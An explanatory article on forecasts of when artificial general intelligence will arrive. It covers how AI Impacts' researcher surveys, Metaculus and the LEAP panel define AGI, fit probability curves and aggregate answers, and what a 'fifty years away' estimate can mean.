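# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the evidence for fifty-year estimates

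## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most or all cognitive work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does a single kind of task, such as translation or chess. No test for AGI is generally accepted, so forecasters have each had to choose their own threshold.

Forecasts of AGI, which the field calls timelines, come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practised forecasters, public prediction websites, mathematical models and the heads of AI companies. Governments, investors and laboratories use them in planning, but the dates vary widely. Some people think AGI already exists. In October 2026, the median estimate on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from the public, was November 2030. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers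 in October 2023 and arrived at 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another.

A forecast that gives only a year is hard to interpret. A full forecast has four parts: the predicted event, a probability for each year, the conditions the forecaster assumes, and the person or group whose opinion it is. Changing any of these can move the date by decades.

### The event

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. Some cover only mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, proposes a score from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. The score does not depend on cost, jobs or robots. At the far end of the list is "transformative AI", AI that changes the world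 at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The best-known forecasts give dates for five different events. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the researcher survey, defines two of them. Some respondents give dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more ...". Others give dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts tells both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

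Small changes to this wording matter. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases HLMI as doing every task better *or* more cheaply, which would be a far easier test. The abbreviation is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues record that an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

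The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people selected for an accurate record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The event the panelists forecast is more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists, which could happen some time after the system first exists. A footnote on the same page describes the threshold differently, as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so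 anyone who quotes the date should say which version they mean.

Metaculus has two questions, each with four tests that one unified system must pass. An early version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, used the name AGI; the site now calls the same target "weakly general" AI. For this question, the system must pass a fairly lenient Turing test (passing for human in conversation), score 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college-admission exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

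The harder question concerns the "first general" AI system. A copy on the prediction site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, sets out the criteria:

- The system must survive a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it.
- Given suitable hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a scale-model Ferrari or something equivalent.
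- It must average 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, with no subject below 75%.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A credible statement from the developers that their system can do all this is enough to settle the question, even without a demonstration.

| Event | Robotics | Cost limit | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Implied, since "every task" includes physical ones | Cheaper than human workers | No |
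| FAOL | Implied, since "every occupation" includes surgeons and truck drivers | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| LEAP's AGI | No | At most five times the cost of human labour | No, but the system must be on sale |
| Metaculus, weakly general | No | None | No |
| Metaculus, first general | Yes | None | No |

These thresholds cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest. 80,000 Hours considers the "first general" criteria too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lax because they leave out long projects and original scientific insight. A system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's AGI, by contrast, could take over nearly all office work without doing any physical work.

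Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's instruction. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake and read FAOL as a question about adoption, and that this may explain part of the gap of about seventy years between two events that should fall close together.

The RAND review is more convincing when it separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably alters productivity, employment or security. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour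 until 2045 could both be right.

### A probability for each year

Few forecasters claim to know the year AGI will arrive. They usually give a cumulative distribution, which shows, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. This probability never falls from one year to the next, because if AGI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050. It need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think AGI might never arrive.

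The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. The lower quartile is the year in which it reaches 25%, and the upper quartile the year in which it reaches 75%. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who write down their beliefs in 2026:

| Chance of AGI by | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 | 2066 | 2076 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 57% | 63% | 75% |
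| Ben | 1% | 3% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

Ana and Ben both have a median of 2056, so a newspaper could report that both expect AGI in thirty years. The median doesn't show that Ana is less certain than Ben in both directions. Her quartiles are 2036 and 2100, while his are 2046 and 2066. She gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the next ten years and a 25% chance of not arriving this century, while Ben gives these outcomes 3% and 1%. A government that believed Ana would start preparing now, but if it believed Ben, it could reasonably attend to other things first.

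The spread also affects how far a forecast's median moves as years pass without AGI. Suppose that 2036 passes without AGI and that neither forecaster has learned anything else. Ana removes the 25% she had placed on the years through 2036, which leaves 75%. Her new median is the year when her old curve reached 62.5%, which is the 25% she removed plus half of the remaining 75%. That year is about 2075, so her median has moved back nineteen years in the ten that have passed. Ben's moves by less than a year. With a wide distribution, the median keeps receding even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind, though this may look like making excuses.

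Real distributions tend to be skewed like Ana's, with a short side towards the present and a long tail into the future. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general system had a median of November 2030 and quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036, so the upper quartile was more than twice as far from the median as the lower one. The tail can be very long. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' page for the question, opened in 2020, still put 1.4% of their probability on dates after 2199.

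Some percentages in published forecasts are predictions of a vote share, not probabilities of the event. In an earlier round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Introducing LEAP* raised a problem with this question, but was not certain it was an error. A panelist should answer "30%" whether they are nearly sure that 30% of colleagues will pick the slow description or think it barely more likely than not. Because the answer only estimates how colleagues will vote, it doesn't show how likely slow progress is.

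### Conditions, and who is speaking

AI Impacts asks its HLMI respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional on that assumption. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of a major disruption before 2047, and that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by then without a disruption and a 10% chance with one. Her unconditional probability of HLMI by 2047 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, so her unconditional median is later than 2047.

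The instruction appears before the HLMI question but not the FAOL question, which Grace and colleagues mention as another possible reason for the gap between the two dates. It is also unclear whether a deliberate slowdown, such as a treaty that limits the training of large models, would count as a "negative disruption", so some respondents may have allowed for regulation while others ignored it. The Metaculus criteria contain no such assumption, so forecasters there have to account for wars, recessions and bans in their dates.

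LEAP's date depends on a different kind of condition. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Headlines tend to give the 2050 date without the condition. Once the 80% is included, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). Linear interpolation between those dates puts the 50% point at around 2057. This conversion is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians across many panelists, and it's possible that no single expert gave both.

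Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make conditional forecasts more often and more deliberately. An official who hears only that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some year cannot tell whether any policy would change that figure. Asking for the date under heavy investment, and again under an international agreement, would show how much the forecaster thinks the choice between them matters. Sarma and colleagues' own analysis largely assumes that investment and technical improvement continue, and leaves aside another "AI winter", a long slump in research of the kind the field has been through before.

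80,000 Hours compares two groups' forecasts of the same event, AGI under Metaculus's four-part definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s, while Metaculus forecasters in January 2025 gave it the same chance of arriving by 2027. The difference comes partly from who answered, since Metaculus appears to attract people with an unusual interest in AI, and partly from when, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released. A forecast should therefore be reported with its month as well as the forecaster's name. Heads of AI companies were meanwhile speaking of AGI in two to five years, but had not clearly defined it.

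A group's date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues averaged all their respondents' probability curves, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median panelist's answer. Neither number necessarily matches any one person's considered view.

### "AGI is fifty years away"

People who give a fifty-year estimate may mean any of three things. One is a median, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving within fifty years and leaves room for a much earlier arrival. The FAOL result is an extreme case. Its median was 93 years after the survey, yet the same curve gave a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years after the survey.

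A speaker may instead mean that fifty years is the earliest plausible date. That is a much stronger claim about the near future, because it gives AGI perhaps a 5% chance of arriving in the next fifty years and puts the speaker's median beyond that, possibly in the next century. Ana and Ben would both reject it. Or the speaker may only mean "not soon", have no probability distribution in mind, and have been just as ready to say "forty years" or "a hundred". Such a remark may be sensible, but nobody can average it with other forecasts or score it afterwards.

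The quickest way to find out what someone means by "fifty years" is to ask for their probability of AGI within ten years. Someone whose median is fifty years might well answer 10%. Someone who regards fifty years as the minimum should answer close to zero, and someone speaking loosely will probably have to stop and think.

A fifty-year estimate also needs a starting date. If made in late 2026, it points to about 2076. The Metaculus median for AGI was also fifty years away in 2020, which meant about 2070. Anyone who has repeated "fifty years" since then has moved the predicted date a year later every year. None of the five events in the first table has a published median close to 2076. FAOL's is forty years later, and the other four are at least 25 years earlier, including LEAP's 2050, which depends on a supposition.

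## How surveys of AI researchers produce a date

The HLMI and FAOL dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gives three years, each with a probability that machines will have reached the threshold by then. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

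| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI median (answers) | FAOL median (answers) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three co-authors described the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The medians for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, and the figures for that round come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Some numbers differ slightly between publications. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 HLMI median as 2059, before it changed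 its code and data cleaning, and the journal version of the paper on the 2023 survey puts the 2016 FAOL median at 2136.

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016, close to a fifty-year estimate, and 18 years away by December 2024. Nearly all of that change came after 2022. But the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving hardly moved. It was 2025 in the first round, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. The median for full automation of labor (FAOL) has always been at least 74 years away.

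### The invitation and the question

Clara, an invented researcher, published a paper in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That is enough to put her on the list for the 2023 round, even if she has never made a forecast or thought about AGI. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), and found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

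In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers a survey invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It kept the description vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. The email offered each researcher $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. AI Impacts had tested the invitation on two small groups, offering payment to only one, and that group replied at a substantially higher rate. In the full survey, AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the 18,459 working addresses.

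AI Impacts gives most questions to random subsets of the respondents, so far fewer people answered the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) than took the survey. Because the subsets are random, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates can't come from asking two different kinds of researcher.

The survey also randomly assigns Clara one of two ways to state her forecast. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half get fixed numbers of years and give the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier questionnaire, which AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

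The two forms ask for points on the same curve, so they ought to yield the same forecast. They don't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, lists the median answer to each question:

| Event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within the stated number of years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
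| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving (the fixed-probabilities form) typically pick one 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by given years (the fixed-years form) typically answer 30% for 20 years away and 50% for 40. After curve fitting and averaging, the median for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years form has produced later dates in every round for which Grace and colleagues report a comparison. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which is why the published date of 2047 falls between 2040 and 2057.

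### From three answers to a curve

Suppose Clara gets the HLMI question with fixed probabilities and gives the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. The analysts first check her answers for mistakes. If she had typed "2043" instead of "20", they would have subtracted 2023. 196 participants gave sets of answers in which the probability falls over time, and the analysts discard those sets.

Clara has still given no probability for 2053, or for any other year between her three. To fill in the rest, AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail into the future. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

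F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du

Two numbers set the curve. The shape, *k*, controls how slowly it rises at the start, and the scale, *θ*, stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve as near as possible to Clara's answers, which means making this sum as small as they can:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

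The best values are a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. The fitted curve then compares with Clara's answers as follows:

| Years from 2023 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's answer | 10% | 50% | none | none | 90% |
| Fitted curve | 9.4% | 50.3% | 70% | 82% | 89.5% |

Clara's fit is good because her answers happen to suit a gamma curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the respondents he examined. One person had put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

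Part of the problem comes from measuring the error by squared differences in probability. By that measure, moving someone from 90% to 99.98% counts as the same error as moving them from 50% to just under 60%, although it's a far greater change of opinion. Adamczewski prefers a logarithmic measure, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. These describe individual respondents better, but neither change makes much difference to the combined result.

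### From many curves to one date

AI Impacts then combines Clara's curve with everyone else's by averaging the probabilities for each year. A second invented respondent, Dev, gets the fixed-years form and also gives the median answers: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. At 20 years, Clara has 50% and Dev 30%, so their average is 40%. At 40 years, it is about 66%. Their average curve reaches 50% after about 27 years, in 2050. That is earlier than 2053, the midpoint between Clara's 2043 and Dev's 2063, because by 2053 Clara's probability is further above 50% than Dev's is below it.

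AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than years because a few extreme answers would dominate an average of years. Some respondents write "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years. Adamczewski calculated that the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, compared with a median of 70.

He also tried taking the median of the probabilities for each year, which gives less weight to a minority with extreme views. Suppose three people put the chance of FAOL by 2045 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. If they put the chance by some much later year at 10%, 95% and 99%, the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and ends above it. The two cross somewhere in the middle, so the year when the chance reaches 50% changes little.

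The choice between the average and the median can greatly change the ends of the curve. When Adamczewski applied the original method to the FAOL answers, the average didn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority's probabilities stay near zero for centuries. He has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and there is no obvious reason to prefer it, since the minority's answers are part of the survey even though they may be wrong.

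Adamczewski moves the headline date by decades by treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is exactly fifty years after the survey, but perhaps hardly any respondents held that view, because the estimate combines one group whose median was 24 years away with another whose median was about 90 years away.

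Individuals disagree even more than these medians suggest. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. For FAOL alone, answers about 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The published charts can hide this disagreement because the narrow band around the average curve shows uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as more people reply. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

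Someone who expects HLMI in fifty years is not an outlier among AI researchers. In 2023, at least 15% of those who got the fixed-probabilities form thought it would take fifty years or more for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%. On the fixed-years form, at least half gave HLMI at most a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Some of this spread may come from the forms rather than from real disagreement, since the same person could well have given a different answer on the other form. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable.

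### Why full automation of labour comes so much later

Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Yet the FAOL date has been more than fifty years later in all four rounds. Portfolio reports that the latest paper still can't explain the gap. What a long wait for FAOL means depends heavily on which explanation is right.

One possible explanation is that respondents expect something to interrupt research, since only the HLMI question tells them to assume no major disruption to science. If this explained the gap, the FAOL date would be a forecast of wars, bans or economic collapse more than of technical difficulty. But respondents would have to think such a disruption very likely. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, by which time HLMI is above 50%. Even if respondents thought a disruption would rule out full automation,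 they would need to put the chance of one by 2051 at 60% or more (0.4 × 50% = 20%). If they thought full automation could still happen after a disruption, the figure would have to be higher. Some AI researchers may be that pessimistic, but it's hard to believe that the typical one is.

Physical work could also explain the gap between the two dates. Respondents may think of "tasks" as things done at a computer, and remember plumbers and nurses only when the question mentions occupations. If so, the HLMI date would be the better guide to AGI as most people define it, and the FAOL date would mainly concern robots. The survey contains some evidence against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated, and many evidently thought of jobs much like their own. The most common category in 2023 was computing and mathematics,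 with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners, whose work is partly physical, with 56.

Naming such an occupation may itself lead people to give a later date. People who get the FAOL question have just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the hardest job they could think of. Those who get the HLMI question are asked about "every task" without these examples and may picture a typical task, although the definition requires all of them. This explanation is the most favourable to a fifty-year estimate, since it implies that people give later dates when they think harder about what full automation involves. But an answer can be too late if people dwell on one difficult example, as well as too early if they ignore such examples.

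Some respondents may also have misread FAOL as a question about adoption. If so, an FAOL forecast of seventy or ninety years would be compatible with AGI arriving in twenty.

Finally, the wording alone may explain the gap. Most respondents have no settled view, and "all occupations" may sound further off than "every task". If so, neither date is a better measure of what researchers believe, and the survey gives some support to both a fifty-year estimate and a twenty-year one.

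Another result from the 2023 round is much closer to the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues project those rates forward without acceleration, and the median projection reaches human level in 19 years. Each answer concerns only one area of AI, though, and reaching human level in every area would take longer.

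AI Impacts could probably narrow down the causes by asking one random group the FAOL question alone and another the same question with the instruction about disruption added. Until someone does this, both dates should appear together, but they usually don't. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

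### Who answers, and when

Earlier surveys show how much the choice of respondents can matter. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh examined who had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The group most willing to reply was people who had chosen to work on AGI, and Walsh suggested that such people may be predisposed to expect it early.

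Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, measured a similar effect directly. They surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, two on AI in general and one on human-level AI. Every forecast differed by a statistically significant amount depending on the conference attended, and people at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. Across all three, the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. The 99% forecast is a fifty-year estimate, and half of that time is for going from 90% to 99%.

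ESPAI avoids the problem of specialist conferences by contacting every author it can find from a fixed set of venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added the other four venues. The wider list doesn't explain the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the rest. Baobao Zhang and colleagues also surveyed authors from those two conferences in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. But they changed the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so their results can't simply fill the gap between the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

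Most of the researchers invited don't reply, but a response rate of 15% isn't unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites an analysis in which the expected response rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so any serious bias would have to come from who decides to begin.

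AI Impacts looked for such a bias by comparing respondents with people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

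These checks can't rule out differences in opinion between people of similar backgrounds, and most of the *FAQ* defends the survey's figures on extinction risk, not its dates. Still, there is little sign that enthusiasts dominate the sample, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is also a weakness, because it suggests that most of the dates are quick guesses by people who know the technology well but have rarely considered the question. Quick guessing would help explain why small changes in wording change the answers so much.

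The 2024 round has further problems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It had to remove nearly a quarter of the 2,052 who replied because it had invited them by mistake. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Including more of these researchers would probably make the date earlier, if they share their executives' short timelines. They would bring inside knowledge of the most advanced systems, but also a financial interest in their employers' success.

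The answers were also more than 18 months old when the paper appeared, since respondents gave them in December 2024. The biggest shift in the series, 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, came in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. Opinion could easily have moved as far again since 2024, so the 2042 median is best read as a record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

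A newer but much smaller poll is weak evidence that it has moved. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. But this definition is easier to meet than HLMI, since the system doesn't have to do physical work, cost less than a human worker, or manage every task.

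## How forecasting panels and public platforms produce a date

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practised forecasting. Forecasting panels recruit people who have, while public platforms let anyone take part and record how accurate their forecasts are. The median dates these projects give for AGI range from 2030 to about 2077.

### The Metaculus median

Metaculus asks each forecaster for a probability curve over future dates, then combines the curves into its Community Prediction. Metaculus describes this as a time-weighted median, in which recent forecasts count for more than old ones.

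The weighting can move the date by years. Suppose five people each give a single year instead of a curve. Three answered long ago, with 2040, 2045 and 2050, and two answered this month, with 2030 and 2032. The ordinary median is 2040. If recent answers count double (an invented weight), the two newcomers hold four-sevenths of the total weight and the median becomes 2032. New forecasters can therefore change the date even if nobody changes their mind.

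Metaculus has also produced a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. But the AGI dates that people quote are Community Predictions, which don't use this weighting.

Metaculus also can't score forecasts on its question about the first general AI system, which opened in August 2020, until a system meets the criteria or the question closes in December 2199. Forecasters who correctly expect AGI in 2030 will receive their points that year, while those who correctly expect it in 2076 will wait fifty years and may not live to receive theirs.

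Someone who cares only about points in the next ten years should therefore answer as though AGI were certain to arrive by then. Ana, the invented forecaster with a median of 2056, gives AGI a 12% chance by 2031 and 25% by 2036. If she assumes arrival by 2036, her chance of arrival by 2031 rises to 48% (12 ÷ 25), so she would submit a median of about 2031. This incentive favours early dates, but there is no evidence that many people act on it, and most may simply say what they think.

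### How the date has moved

The table gives the median for the first general AI system. The figures for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and the 2022 figure comes from Rose Hadshar's writing about a forecasting tournament. The others come from copies of Metaculus' own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
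|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | – |
| October 2022 | – | 2040 | – |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The 2020 figure is the least certain. 80,000 Hours calls the fifty-year wait a median in its text but a mean in its chart caption. For a distribution with a long tail, the mean is usually later than the median.

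If the figure is roughly right, the median had already moved about thirty years earlier when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The date given by AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and moved earlier only in the following round. One team of forecasters in Hadshar's tournament noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months" and attributed the drop to a run of new models, including the language model GPT-3 and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

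In 2025 the Metaculus median moved the other way, from April 2030 in February to a date 38 months later by the end of October. Part of this shift would happen to any wide forecast as time passes without AGI. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, twenty months away. If that probability was spread evenly, about 10 percentage points of it had expired by the end of October 2025. The new median would then be the date by which the February forecast gave a 55% chance of AGI. Linear interpolation puts that date about 19 months after April 2030, which would account for half the observed shift. The true share is probably smaller, because forecasters tend to put less probability on the first few months than on later ones.

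New forecasters may account for some of the rest, since the number taking part rose from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August. But other people were also moving their dates later. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that tracks published timelines, found that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford did so over 2025, and that only one person it followed moved earlier. But between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their date moved it earlier.

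Metaculus followed later in the year. Its list of AGI questions still showed October 2032 in late July 2026, so most of the shift to November 2030 happened within three months. Passing time can't explain a shift to an earlier date, so it must come from new information, new participants or both.

The site's feature for recording "key factors" behind a forecast isn't much help. In October 2025, the two factors with the most votes on the easier question, about "weakly general" AI, were a war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. Serious suggestions, such as delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, had one vote or none.

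That easier question is the older one. A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median later reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the first median. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system. By late October 2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027 and the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either some forecasts were out of date, or some forecasters thought an existing system would qualify once someone ran the tests.

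Metaculus forecasters don't necessarily expect a system that passes these tests to transform the world. In October 2025, their median date for the first general system was August 2033. Some time later, the Metaculus forecast for "transformative AI" was February 2044. Only 164 people had answered that question, compared with about 1,800 for the other, so the ten-year gap may partly reflect who answered.

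### LEAP's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in 2025. The initial experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether an average moved because panelists changed their minds or because different people answered, which is hard to do on Metaculus. In the first and eighth waves, it asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, opinions shifted modestly over nine months, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'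 from 7.50 to 7.89.

An expert's profession does little to predict their forecasts. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Experts within each profession still disagree, and each is unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to individuals' own uncertainty. Even if the panelists all agreed, their individual uncertainty would leave a wide range of dates.

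The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026:

| Group | Chance before 2100 | Lower quartile, if it happens | Median, if it happens | Upper quartile, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | – | 2047 | – |

The years in the table assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the experts' median becomes about 2057, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 × 62.5% = 50%).

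Three invented panelists show how far off this conversion from group medians can be:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens | Own unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50% | 2040 | 2100 |
| Finn | 80% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| Gita | 95% | 2070 | about 2071 |

The group medians of 80% and 2050 give a date of 2057, but the middle panelist's own date is 2071. If Eva and Gita swapped their conditional years, the group medians would stay the same and the middle date would be 2057. The 2057 figure is therefore only illustrative, though the institute could check it by calculating each panelist's unconditional date and then taking the median of those dates.

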